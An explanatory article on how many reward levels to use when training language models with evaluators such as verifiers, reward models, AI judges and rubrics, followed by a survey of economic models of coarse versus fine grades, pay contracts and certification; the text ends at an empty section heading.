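# How coarse or fine reward signals should be for AI systems that learn from evaluators

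## Grades, rewards and what coarseness means

A grade is coarse if it has few possible values and fine if it has many. A teacher can mark the same essay 73, B or "pass", and these marks give the student different amounts of information about the teacher's opinion. A 73 distinguishes the essay from one that deserved 74, but both would get a B, and every essay above the pass mark would get a "pass". Similarly, a tester can report that a computer program passed 73 out of 100 tests, or only that it works or is broken.

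When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, such as essays or programs, and an evaluator grades them. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that answers with good grades become more likely. The evaluator can be a person, a program or another neural network, and its grade, expressed as a number, is the reward. Developers must decide how many different rewards the evaluator can give, much as a school must decide on a grading scale.

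### How a language model learns from a score

Researchers who train language models treat a model as a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) reduces the basic training update to a product of two parts. The first is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make a given answer more likely, and the second is a number for how good the answer was. A positive number makes the answer more likely, a negative number makes it less likely, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

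The raw reward would serve badly as that number. On a scale from 0 to 100, a poor answer with 20 points would still get a push upwards. Training methods therefore subtract a baseline first, and they differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, the model answers the same prompt several times and the group's average reward is the baseline. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, for example, drew 16 answers to each prompt. The result is the answer's advantage:

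A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. In practice, as *OR Else* (2026) sets out, the formula includes a tiny positive constant to prevent division by zero when all the rewards are equal. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer receives the same advantage, so training makes a good sentence in a bad answer less likely, along with the rest of the answer.

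This works like grading on a curve in a very small class. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the advantages unchanged, and so does multiplying every score by ten, apart from the effect of the tiny constant. A scale from 0 to 100 on which the evaluator only gives multiples of ten is therefore no finer for the model than a whole-number scale from 0 to 10. The advantages depend only on which answers get different rewards and how large the gaps between them are compared with the spread of the group.

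### One group of answers on several scales

Suppose a model answers a prompt eight times and an evaluator gives the answers 9, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4, 4 and 2 points out of ten. The mean is 5.5, and the standard deviation is about 2.06 if the sum of squared deviations is divided by eight. Some software divides by seven, which brings every advantage slightly closer to zero. The table gives the advantages on the ten-point scale and on three coarser scales derived from it. The three-band scale gives a reward of 2 for scores of 8 and above, 1 for scores of 5 to 7, and 0 for scores below 5.

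| Score | Ten-point scale | Three bands | Pass mark 7 | Pass mark 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +1.70 | +1.89 | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| 7 (two answers) | +0.73 | +0.38 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| 6 | +0.24 | +0.38 | −0.77 | −0.38 |
| 5 | −0.24 | +0.38 | −0.77 | −0.38 |
| 4 (two answers) | −0.73 | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.38 |
| 2 | −1.70 | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

With a pass mark of 7, three answers pass and five fail. Training reinforces the 9 and the two 7s equally, so the model can't learn from this group that the 9 was the better answer. Training also penalizes the 6 as much as the 2, although on the ten-point scale the 6 was slightly above the group's average and would have become more likely. A coarse grade can therefore blur distinctions and also reverse the direction of the update for answers between the group's mean score and the pass mark. Raising the pass mark to 9 reverses the update for the two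 7s as well.

With a pass mark of 10, all eight answers fail. Each reward equals the mean, so each advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens when all eight pass. How often all the answers in a group pass or all fail depends on how hard the prompt is for the model and how many answers it gives.

*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) shows that when rewards are only 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on q, the share of answers in the group that pass. A passing answer gets √((1 − q)/q) and a failing one gets −√(q/(1 − q)). With three passes in eight, these are +1.29 and −0.77. With one pass in eight, the passing answer gets +2.65, and with four in eight, each pass gets +1. So even pass/fail rewards give more weight to a success on a prompt that the model usually fails than to a success on an easy one, but they don't distinguish better passing answers from worse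 ones.

Lambert describes a variant called Dr. GRPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues in 2025, which does not divide by s. They dropped the division because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, where the spread is small. Lambert sees a drawback in leaving it out, since a hard prompt with one correct answer may be the kind a model can learn the most from. Without the division, the lone success in eight gets +0.875 instead of +2.65, and the values depend on the length of the scale. The 9 in the example gets +3.5 on the ten-point scale and +0.625 under a pass mark of 7. A developer who changes the number of levels under this variant may also change the size of the updates without meaning to.

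With fine scores, the standard formula can turn a tiny gap into a large advantage. If seven answers in a group score 7.0 and one scores 7.1, the 7.1 gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone pass among seven failures. This is useful if the tenth of a point reflects real quality, but if the evaluator assigned it arbitrarily, the formula strongly pushes the model towards an answer that is no better than the others. Even on the ten-point scale, the 5 and the 6 in the table get pushes in opposite directions, though few graders would be confident in the difference between them.

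### Verifiers, reward models and AI judges

How many levels a reward can usefully have depends first on what produces it. Three kinds of evaluator are in common use.

A verifier checks an answer against a reference answer or runs it through a set of tests. For an arithmetic question, a short program extracts the final number and compares it with the known solution. The verifier usually outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, which is about as coarse as a reward can be. Verifiers can also give finer rewards. For code, Lambert writes that some developers give 1 only if every test passes, while others give partial credit in proportion to the tests passed, so that ten tests yield eleven possible rewards.

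Coarse rewards of this kind have produced large gains. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for correct final answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The rewards did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The model's average accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This is good evidence that a model can learn a great deal from right-or-wrong grades when the answers are checkable and some attempts succeed from the start. It does not show whether a finer reward would have done better or worse on the same problems.

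Most essays and most requests for advice have no answer key. A reward model, which is a neural network trained on human preferences, can still give any answer a continuous score. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training fits the scores so that the difference between them predicts the choice. Under the standard formula, called Bradley–Terry, a one-point lead means a predicted 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scored answer, and a two-point lead means 88%. The scores have no natural zero, but this doesn't matter in GRPO because it subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score.

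A reward model's scores are much finer than the human judgements behind them. Each training example usually records only which of two answers a person preferred. Even where people rate answers from 1 to 5, Lambert notes, the most common practice is to reduce the ratings to a winner and a loser. Meta used how much better the winner was rated when it trained Llama 2, but dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. The reward model turns many two-way choices into a scale with practically unlimited levels, so two different answers will almost never tie, even if they are equally good.

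The third kind of evaluator is an AI judge, a language model prompted to grade answers. The developer sets the scale in the prompt. A judge can pick the better of two answers or call a tie, or it can give marks from 1 to 10, as in one of the baselines that Gunjal and colleagues used. How reliably judges use a scale that fine has to be measured.

Developers often use the three kinds together, so one model can learn from rewards of quite different coarseness during its training. Guo and colleagues added a reinforcement-learning stage for helpfulness and harmlessness to the later DeepSeek-R1, and its evaluators included a reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model trained with rule-based checkers for logic and code, a reward model that compared each answer with a fixed reference for tasks without a checkable result, and an AI judge with three levels (satisfied, partially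 satisfied, unsatisfied) for research reports.

### Rubrics: coarse items, fine totals

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that developers of production models increasingly use rubric-like criteria in training, though the public documentation is often incomplete.

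Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt. An AI judge decides, yes or no, whether the response satisfies each item. The reward is the total weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight of all items, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Items marked "essential" weigh 1.0, "important" ones 0.7, "optional" ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a named pitfall 0.9. A verifier is a special case of this method in which the rubric has one item.

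Each decision in this scheme has only two outcomes, but the total score is fairly fine. Ten items of equal weight allow eleven different scores. With the weights above, a rubric of four essential items, three important ones, two optional ones and one pitfall allows 60. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark from 1 to 10. That mark has only ten levels, although it looks more like a fine grade than a checklist does.

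The rule for combining rubric items, applied as the last step, determines how coarse or fine the reward is. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, illustrate their rubrics with a question about what to do when someone has chest pain. Advising immediate emergency evaluation earns two points, mentioning a call to the emergency services earns two, and naming the warning signs that make the case more urgent earns one. Setting aside a further item about unsafe medication advice, an answer that meets the first two items but omits the warning signs earns four of the five points. A weighted sum gives this answer 0.8, while a rule that requires every item gives it 0, the same as an answer that meets none of them. Ahmadi and colleagues chose continuous rewards over a binary rule to keep partial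 credit for answers that meet only some of the requirements.

### Levels are not the same as density

The number of levels is easily confused with reward density, which is how often a reward arrives during a task. A school can give one fine mark at the end of the year or a tick or cross every week. The evaluators that Lambert describes cover all four combinations:

| | Few values | Many values |
|---|---|---|
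| One reward at the end | A verifier's 0 or 1 | A reward model's score for the whole answer |
| Many rewards along the way | A process reward model's −1, 0 or 1 for each reasoning step | An outcome reward model's estimate, at each token, of the chance that the answer will end up correct |

A process reward model, which grades the steps of an argument one by one, is dense and coarse. Its grades can show where the argument went wrong but not how badly. An ordinary reward model does the opposite, giving the whole output a finely graded score that doesn't show which part earned it. Shan and Shao make a related distinction for rubrics, between splitting a goal into checklist items and scoring smaller stretches of text. A rubric with twenty items that all apply to the finished essay still produces one reward, at the end.

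The literature's use of "sparse" can be confusing. *MT-EditFlow* (2026), on training models to edit an image over several turns, compares three ways for an AI judge to score a sequence of edits. The strictest gives 1 if every turn succeeds and 0 otherwise, another gives the share of turns that succeed, and the third averages marks from 1 to 5 over the turns. For a sequence of four edits, these rules allow 2, 5 and 17 different rewards respectively. The paper describes the strict rule as extremely sparse, meaning that it seldom gives a reward above zero. If each edit independently has a 50% chance of success, only one sequence in sixteen earns the reward. But all three rules produce a single number for the whole sequence, so they have the same density in the sense used here. The strict rule differs from the others in having only two levels and a very high pass mark, and a developer can change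 either without giving the model any feedback partway through the task.

### Effort, sorting and gaming

Schools chose between coarse and fine grades long before AI developers did, and economists and education researchers have studied three effects of the choice. It affects effort, because a pass/fail scale gives students a reason to work harder only if the extra work might lift them over the pass mark. It affects sorting, in which employers and universities use grades to tell stronger candidates from weaker ones, because grades can't distinguish two students who received the same one. It also affects gaming, in which students or teachers raise a grade without any gain in learning, because a cutoff makes a few points matter a great deal, but only to students just below it.

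## Economic models of effort under coarse and fine grades

*Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) makes the best-known economic argument that coarse grades can make students work harder than exact scores do. It treats an exam as a game of status, in which students care mainly about their rank in the class. Each student chooses how hard to work, effort and luck determine the score, and the teacher sorts the scores into grades. Students with the same grade have the same status, so coarser grades create ties, which change what a student can gain by working.

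*Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2007) takes its measure of status from an earlier version of Dubey and Geanakoplos's model. A student's payoff is the number of classmates with a lower grade minus the number with a higher one. If one student in a class of ten gets an A and the rest get a B, the A is worth +9 and each B is worth −1. Payoffs across the class always add up to zero. Moldovanu and colleagues also list the assumptions behind Dubey and Geanakoplos's main results, which are that students know each other's abilities, that they can only work or shirk, and that the teacher wants all of them to work.

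### Two students under five grading schemes

A class of two students is enough to show the mechanism. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Dubey and Geanakoplos. The strong student scores 80 to 100 after working and 70 to 90 after shirking. The weak student scores 50 to 70 after working and 40 to 60 after shirking. All scores within a range are equally likely, and working is as bad for each student as losing 0.2 points of status.

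If the teacher posts exact scores, the strong student ranks first whether or not either student works. Working would raise either student's expected score by ten points but wouldn't change the ranking, so neither works.

Now suppose the teacher gives an A from 90 points, a B from 60 and a C below that. The strong student gets an A half the time and a B otherwise after working, and always gets a B after shirking. The weak student gets a B half the time and a C otherwise after working, and always gets a C after shirking. If both work, the four possible pairs of grades are equally likely. The strong student ranks higher in three of them and ties in the fourth, where both get a B, so expected status is +0.75 for the strong student and −0.75 for the weak one. By shirking, the strong student would drop to +0.5 and the weak student to −1. Each therefore gains 0.25 in status from working and loses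 0.2 from the effort, so both work.

The table compares this scheme with four others. Each figure assumes that the other student works.

| Grading scheme | Strong student's gain from working | Weak student's gain from working |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 0 | 0 |
| A from 90, B from 60, C below | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A from 80, B from 60, C below | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pass mark 90 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pass mark 60 | 0 | 0.5 |

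Dubey and Geanakoplos prove that when students' abilities differ widely, the best absolute scheme (one with fixed cutoffs) is always coarse. In the example, the B covers both the strong student's bad results and the weak student's good ones, so each has something to gain or lose. If the teacher split the B at 70 points, the strong student would again be sure of coming first, and both would stop working. But two grades are too few for this class, because a single pass mark can give either the strong student or the weak student a reason to work, but not both.

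They also prove that the best scheme awards fewer A's than there are top students. In the example, with the A starting at 90, the one strong student gets it only half the time. Lowering the cutoff to 80 would guarantee the strong student an A for working, but the weak student would then gain nothing by moving from a C to a B, because nobody else would be at B to tie with. Awarding fewer A's leaves some strong students in the grade below, where weaker students can match them.

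Among equally able students, the case for coarse grades depends on how luck affects those who shirk. Suppose one student prepares a single topic and has an equal chance of scoring 90, if it comes up, or 40, if it doesn't. A classmate who prepares everything scores 75. With exact scores, the first student ranks above the classmate half the time and below half the time, so their expected status is zero, the same as if both had worked hard. With a pass mark of 70, the first student ties half the time and ranks below half the time, so shirking lowers their expected status by half a point. Dubey and Geanakoplos characterize the best scheme for equally able students by comparing, over ranges of scores, how students perform when they work and when they shirk. In this example, the highest passing scores come from students who shirked, so a teacher who distinguishes between passing scores rewards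 shirking.

Dubey and Geanakoplos find absolute grading better than grading on a curve, provided that students' scores are independent. In the class of two, a curve that gives the higher scorer the better grade has the same effect as posting the scores, since the strong student always scores higher. Independence matters because an unexpectedly hard exam lowers everyone's score, which can lower grades under fixed cutoffs but not under a curve.

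The argument assumes that students compare themselves with others. If the two students cared only about their own scores, exact scores would give both a reason to work, because each would gain ten points. Coarse grades would then not be needed to motivate either student, and they could remove the incentive for any student whose score stays within the same band with or without effort. Onuchic and Ray note in *Conveying Value via Categories* (2021) that Dubey and Geanakoplos also allow for cardinal comparisons, in which the size of a lead matters and not just rank, and still often find coarse categories best.

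Some economists distrust models that write a taste for status directly into people's preferences, because a modeller who may adjust preferences at will can explain anything. Moldovanu and colleagues, who attribute this objection to Postlewaite, reply that how to model status concerns is secondary for them. They ask which categories work best given that people care about relative position, whatever the reason. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't show how much of a real student's motivation comes from rank.

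### How the spread of ability changes the best ranking

Moldovanu and colleagues kept the assumption that people care about status but changed most of the others. In their model, people choose any amount of effort, output equals effort with no luck involved, and nobody knows anyone else's ability. The organizer, who wants the highest total effort, ranks people by output and divides the ranking into status categories of fixed sizes, which amounts to grading on a curve.

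Under these assumptions, the finest ranking maximizes effort whenever the distribution of ability has an increasing failure rate, a technical condition that holds for many common distributions, including the uniform and the normal. Roughly, it means that talent does not thin out too slowly towards the top. If outstanding talent is rare enough (the distribution function of ability is sufficiently concave), the best scheme has only two categories, one for the top performer and one for everybody else. The top category holds exactly one person in every optimal scheme.

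Even where the finest ranking is best, using just two categories produces at least half as much total effort. An organizer who finds many categories hard to administer might therefore prefer two, but could lose up to half the total effort.

The result that the top category should hold only one person depends on how effort turns into rank. In a lottery contest, working harder improves a person's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. *Status classification by lottery contests* derives conditions under which the optimal categories get larger towards the top, so that more people hold high status than low. Dubey and Geanakoplos reach the opposite conclusion about the size of the elite, although people care about relative position in both models.

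*Optimal grading contests* (Goel, 2022) models students who compete for wages instead of status. Employers see only a student's grade and pay the average wage that students with that grade deserve, so a grade is valuable for what it signals to them. Each student has a private cost per unit of effort between 0 and 1, and a low cost means high ability. The teacher again grades by rank and wants to maximize expected effort.

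The table uses Goel's formulas to calculate the expected effort per student in a group of three, where employers would pay 3 to the ablest, 2 to the middle one and 1 to the least able if they knew which was which. It compares two populations. In the first, the share of students whose cost of effort is below θ is θ², so most find effort costly and only 1% have a cost below 0.1. In the second, the share is θ^0.6, so about 25% have a cost below 0.1.

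| Grades | Wages | Few very able students | Many very able students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 3, 2, 1 | 1.33 | 6.00 |
| Top student, then the rest | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.80 | 6.75 |
| Top two students, then the last | 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.20 | 2.25 |

The full ranking produces the most effort when few students are very able, but when many are, the teacher gets more effort by singling out the best student and grouping the other two together. A wage of 2 for second place encourages students who have little hope of coming first, but it also lets very able students settle for second.

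Goel finds four cases, which depend on the function h(t) = t/F⁻¹(t), where F⁻¹(t) is the cost below which a share t of the students fall. If h is increasing and concave, the full ranking is best. If it is increasing and convex, three grades are best, with one for the top student, one for the bottom student and one for everybody between them. If h is decreasing and concave, the teacher should rank the students down to some place and give the rest the same grade. If it is decreasing and convex, the best scheme has at most three grades. The top student gets a separate grade in all four cases. Goel says he has no plain interpretation of the condition that separates the concave cases from the convex ones. In the families of distributions he examines, though, coarse grades suit populations with a lot of weight on extremely high or extremely low ability. The result is hard to apply because a school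 would need to know the shape of the ability distribution in some detail to tell which case it was in.

### Where to put the pass mark

A school that gives only two grades still has to decide how strict to be. *School-Based Statistical Discrimination* (Bizzotto and Vigier, 2023), also known as *Sorting and Grading*, compares tough and lenient pass/fail rules. In its model, a student becomes either productive or unproductive, with probabilities that depend on ability and effort. The school's test is sometimes wrong. Employers see the school and the grade, and pay a wage equal to the probability that the student is productive.

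Suppose the best available test can have either a tough or a lenient pass rule. Under the tough rule, all unproductive students fail, but so do 20% of productive ones. Under the lenient rule, all productive students pass, but so do 20% of unproductive ones. A student's incentive to work is the gap between the wages after a pass and after a fail. The following figures come from applying Bizzotto and Vigier's wage formulas to these error rates, holding fixed employers' beliefs about the school.

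| Share of the school's students thought productive | Wage gap, tough rule | Wage gap, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.95 |

At the weak school, employers expect little of students. Passing under the tough rule proves that a student is productive and raises the wage from 0.05 to 1. Passing under the lenient rule would raise it only from 0 to 0.56, because many of those who pass are unproductive. At the strong school, employers already think well of the students. Even a student who fails under the tough rule gets 0.44, since many productive students fail too, but failing under the lenient rule shows that a student is unproductive and lowers the wage to 0.

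Bizzotto and Vigier prove that a school that wants to maximize student effort should choose the toughest grading rule if its students' average ability is below a certain level, and the most lenient rule if their average is above it. A rule between these extremes is always worse than one of them. They also find that combining two schools with the same grading rule increases effort, because employers then learn less from the school's name and rely more on the grade.

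This result concerns how strict the grading is, not the number of grades, since every rule in the model has two grades. It also depends on the test making errors, because with a perfect test each student's wage would equal their true productivity and every school could achieve the ideal level of effort. A lenient pass mark for strong students does not contradict Dubey and Geanakoplos's small elite, because the two models use grades differently. In Bizzotto and Vigier's model, a strong student works to avoid a fail, which employers would read as a sign of shirking, and does not care whether classmates also pass.

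### Students who compare a grade with their own expectations

Grades can also affect later work by encouraging or discouraging students. *What is Best for Students, Numerical Scores or Letter Grades?* (Micha, Sekar and Shah, IJCAI 2024) models this effect for students who do not care about rank. Each student has a true quality q and gets scores that vary around it. A grade above q raises the student's quality for the next test by a fraction α_m of the difference, and a grade below q lowers it by a fraction α_d. Students read a letter grade as the midpoint of its band, so a letter that covers 80 to 90 counts as 85.

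A student of quality 85 who scores 81 would be discouraged by the exact score but unaffected by that letter. For a student of quality 91 who scores 89, the letter is worse, since it feels like an 85. Averaged over all students, and provided that qualities and scores are distributed symmetrically, the change in quality after one test is

(α_m − α_d)/2 × the average distance between a student's quality and grade.

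Micha and colleagues expect discouragement to be the stronger force, based on psychological research on negative events. If it is, the average change is a loss, and the scheme with grades closer to students' true qualities is better. Under further conditions, mainly that scores are fairly close to quality, the better scheme is to report the exact score.

Micha and colleagues simulated 5,000 students and found that, when discouragement was the stronger force, exact scores did better over two tests but letter grades did better over about six or more. Over four tests, exact scores did better whichever force was stronger.

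A rough calculation using the settings from one of the simulations helps to explain the reversal. Scores vary around quality with a standard deviation of 1.5 points out of 100, α_m is 0.2 and α_d is 0.5. Each exact score then lowers the average student's quality by about 0.18 points, for a total of 0.90 after five grades. With eight letters, each 12.5 points wide, the first grade lowers quality more, by about 0.47 points. But students above the midpoint of their band drift down to it quickly and then stop, while those below it rise to it slowly, so the average loss after five grades is still only about 0.46. (This ignores scores that cross into a neighbouring band.) The coarse scale protects students in the long run because small random errors no longer affect their grades once they have settled near a midpoint.

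This model does not contradict the status models, because its students never decide how hard to work. It adds a separate concern, that noisy feedback can do harm when people react more strongly to bad news than to good. The result depends heavily on the assumption that students read a letter grade as the midpoint of its range. A student who took an 80-to-90 letter to mean "nearly 90" would react differently.

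### Pay contracts and the value of extra information

Employers face a similar choice when they tie pay to performance, and the standard economic result favours fine information. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an employer who cannot see how hard an employee works but can see the output, which depends on effort and luck. A fixed wage would protect the employee, who dislikes risk, from bad luck but give them no reason to work. Tying pay to output gives them a reason to work but exposes them to luck, and the employer must compensate them for that risk.

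The best contract balances these two considerations separately for every level of output x. For an employer who is neutral towards risk, it satisfies

1/U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x, a)/f(x, a)

Here s(x) is the pay for output x, U′ is the value to the employee of a little more money, a is effort, and f is the probability (or probability density) of x given that effort. The ratio f_a/f measures the proportional change in the probability of x from a little extra effort. The constants λ and μ set the general level of pay and the strength of the incentive. Pay should therefore rise with how strongly an output suggests effort, which may differ from how valuable the output is to the employer.

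Suppose the employer also observes a second signal, y. Holmstrom's informativeness principle is that a contract using y can make both parties better off if and only if y is informative, meaning that it reveals something about effort that x does not. A very noisy signal can still be informative, as long as it is not purely random. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. If the machine can also break down because of a component he does not control, the best contract pays him more when that component caused the breakdown than when one of his own did.

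Applied to grades, the principle means that an evaluator who converts scores into bands loses useful information whenever the scores within a band differ in what they suggest about effort. If they don't differ, the coarse grade is enough. Holmstrom's treatment of accident insurance contains such a case. Suppose that careful driving makes accidents rarer but does not affect how bad they are. The size of the damage then provides no information about care, so a risk-neutral insurer should charge the driver the same amount after every accident. To set this charge, the insurer needs to know only whether an accident happened.

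The proof considers only small changes in effort, but a real employee may be tempted to stop working altogether. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that the principle can fail for this reason. It replaces Holmstrom's condition with a broader one, global informativeness, and proves that a signal that meets it has positive value except in rare, finely balanced cases, so the principle's practical message still largely holds.

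Holmstrom's result is compatible with Dubey and Geanakoplos's finding that exact scores can be harmful, because the two models differ in who decides what a score is worth. Holmstrom's employer sets the pay scale and can ignore any information that does not help, so more information can never hurt. A teacher who posts exact scores cannot stop students from ranking themselves by them, so publishing the scores also fixes the rewards. This is why the teacher in the class of two uses coarse grades. A teacher who could pay each student directly for working harder than expected would have good reason to look at exact scores.

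### When two pay levels are enough

The informativeness principle establishes that extra information has value, but not how much. An invented example gives an idea of the amount. An employee's performance can be poor, fair, good or excellent. The employee values an amount of money at its square root, effort reduces that value by 0.8, and the job must offer an average value of 3 before subtracting the 0.8.

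| | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance after working | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Chance after shirking | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Pay, cheapest contract | 1.03 | 7.12 | 10.37 | 12.23 |
| Pay, cheapest contract with two levels | 0.36 | 10.67 | 10.67 | 10.67 |

Without the incentive problem, a fixed wage of 9 would be enough. The contract with four levels costs the employer 9.53 on average, and the one with two levels costs 9.64. Going from no incentive to two levels makes effort possible, and adding two more levels saves about 1% of the wage bill. Holmstrom points out that a two-level use of a new signal is enough to improve a contract, and suggests that two-level contracts may be so common because of this and their simplicity.

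Finely graded pay has an advantage here only because the employee dislikes risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that an employer gains nothing from monitoring the effort of a risk-neutral employee, who can bear the whole risk of the outcome. For such an employee, two-level and four-level contracts that give the same incentive can cost the same on average.

Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, examined agreements that no court will enforce, such as an informal promise of a bonus. An employer will keep the promise only if breaking it would cost more in lost future business than the bonus, so the value of the continuing relationship limits the gap between the highest and lowest pay. Under that limit, if both sides are risk-neutral and the employer cannot observe effort, the best contract needs only two levels of pay.

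For example, take the probabilities in the performance table and suppose that the relationship is valuable enough to make a bonus of up to 100 credible. If the employer pays 100 for good or excellent performance and nothing otherwise, working raises the chance of the bonus from 30% to 70% and is worth 40 to the employee. A finer scale of 0, 33, 67 and 100 makes working worth only 33, because it pays 33 for fair performance, which shirking makes more likely, and only 67 for good performance. Paying 100 only for excellent performance makes working worth 30. If effort costs the employee 38, only the two-level contract with the cutoff between fair and good will motivate the employee to work. If a court enforced larger bonuses, this contract would lose its advantage, because the employer could raise every bonus on the finer scale by 20%, bringing the top bonus to 120 and the value of working to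 40.

When the size of the reward is limited and risk is not a concern, every outcome that suggests effort should earn the maximum and every other outcome the minimum. Levin's result is compatible with Holmstrom's because the employer still needs to observe performance well enough to place the cutoff correctly. Levin also finds that when only employees know how hard effort is for them, the best agreement may require the same effort however hard it is.

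In *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, MacLeod (2003) considers the case where nobody else can check an employer's opinion of an employee's work. If a bad review saves the employer money, the employer has a motive to write one. The contract must therefore leave the employer equally well off after a good review and a bad one, so any pay the employee loses must be wasted, go to a third party, or be used up in a conflict. MacLeod concludes that pay should vary less than it would with verifiable measures of performance. In the extreme case, where the employee has no independent idea of how the employer rates the work, every evaluation except the worst leads to the same pay.

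In the example, this rule produces the same two levels of pay as before, 0.36 after a poor performance and 10.67 otherwise. But the employer now spends 10.67 every time, even when the employee receives only 0.36. Under an enforceable contract, the employer would spend 9.64 on average. Punishing only the worst result keeps the waste rare, because a hard-working employee performs poorly 10% of the time. If the employer also withheld pay after a fair performance, the cost would rise to 12.96. Levin's cutoff falls between fair and good because the employer in his model has to get the most incentive out of a limited bonus, while MacLeod's falls between poor and fair because the employer in his model has to waste as little as possible.

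In MacLeod's model, compression weakens as the employee's own assessment correlates more closely with the employer's. If the two assessments always match, the employee can recognize an unfair review, and the best contract is again the finely graded one that Holmstrom's formula gives.

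## Economic models of sorting and manipulation

Employers, graduate schools and customers use grades to judge people and products they have not tested themselves. A grading scale serves them well if it brings their estimates of quality close to the truth, which economists often measure by the average squared error. Coarse grades can inform them better than exact scores only when candidates can avoid the test or game it. If every candidate had to take the test and nobody could manipulate it, exact scores would be at least as informative, since anyone who preferred coarse grades could derive them from the scores.

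### Candidates who can refuse a grade

Many certifiers measure quality finely but publish only a seal of approval. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) explains this by noting that certification is often voluntary. A company with a mediocre product has little reason to pay for a certificate showing that the product is mediocre.

In their simplest case, quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each candidate knows their own quality, can pay c to take a perfectly accurate test, and wants the public's estimate of their quality to be as high as possible. Suppose the certifier publishes exact scores and everyone below some quality x stays away. The public then assumes an uncertified candidate has the average quality of that group, x/2. A candidate of quality x is indifferent between applying and staying away when x − c = x/2, so x = 2c. If c is 0.4, only candidates above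 0.8 apply. A candidate of quality 0.6 would be left with 0.2 after paying for the test, but gets 0.4 by staying away.

With a pass mark of 0.5, passing raises the public's estimate from 0.25 to 0.75. This gain of 0.5 is more than 0.4, so everyone above the pass mark applies. A third scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call honors grading, reports the best candidates' qualities exactly and gives the next group a plain pass. If c is 0.4, the plain pass covers qualities from 0.4 to 0.8.

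| Scheme | Who applies | Average squared error | If c = 0.1 | If c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Quality above 2c | (2/3)c³ | 0.0007 | 0.0427 |
| Pass/fail | Quality above 0.5 | 1/48 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |
| Honors | Quality above c | c³/6 | 0.0002 | 0.0107 |

Pass/fail informs the public better than exact scores once the cost exceeds about 0.31, and honors grading does better than either. With other distributions of quality, pass/fail can beat honors. For example, if low quality is more common than high quality, with density 2 − 2q, pass/fail is best at costs above about 0.41. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that the most informative scheme in their model is always either pass/fail or honors, never exact grading. If the public has different expectations of the groups graded on the same scale, several coarse letter grades can be best.

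These results hold only if certification is voluntary and costly. As the cost approaches zero, the best scheme reports almost everyone's quality exactly. If the test is compulsory, a coarse grade cannot affect who takes it and only hides information. The model takes quality as given, so it leaves out any effect of grades on effort.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary eco-labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory ones gave fine or exact grades. Five is a small sample, and voluntary labels might be coarse because customers like simple labels. But when the US Federal Trade Commission considered replacing the exact figures on its mandatory energy label with stars, it found that consumers learned most from exact energy costs.

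### What pooling costs an employer

When candidates can't opt out, coarse grades make selection worse because they create ties. Suppose an employer hires one of two applicants whose qualities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The person hired has an average quality of 0.67 if the employer sees exact scores, 0.625 if the employer sees only whether each applicant scored above 0.5, and 0.5 if the employer picks at random. Pass/fail grades thus provide three quarters of the improvement over random choice that exact scores do.

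With ten applicants, exact scores raise the average quality of the person hired to 0.91, but a pass mark of 0.5 raises it only to 0.75, because about five applicants pass and the employer has to choose among them at random. The best single pass mark, about 0.77, gives an average of 0.85. A coarse grade can be nearly as useful as an exact score if the pass mark suits the decision, but employers with different numbers of applicants need different pass marks.

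Some institutions deliberately pool candidates, giving up information to help some of them. Harbaugh and Rasmusen discuss a model by Ostrovsky and Schwarz in which a college helps its weaker students get jobs by giving them the same grades as stronger ones. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) considers a designer who wants to redistribute towards people who find effort harder. In one of its examples, the best rating pools results from about the 6th to the 71st percentile and reports the rest exactly. The paper suggests this as an alternative to making standardized tests optional, because it keeps the incentives at the extremes.

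### Grades from courses of different difficulty

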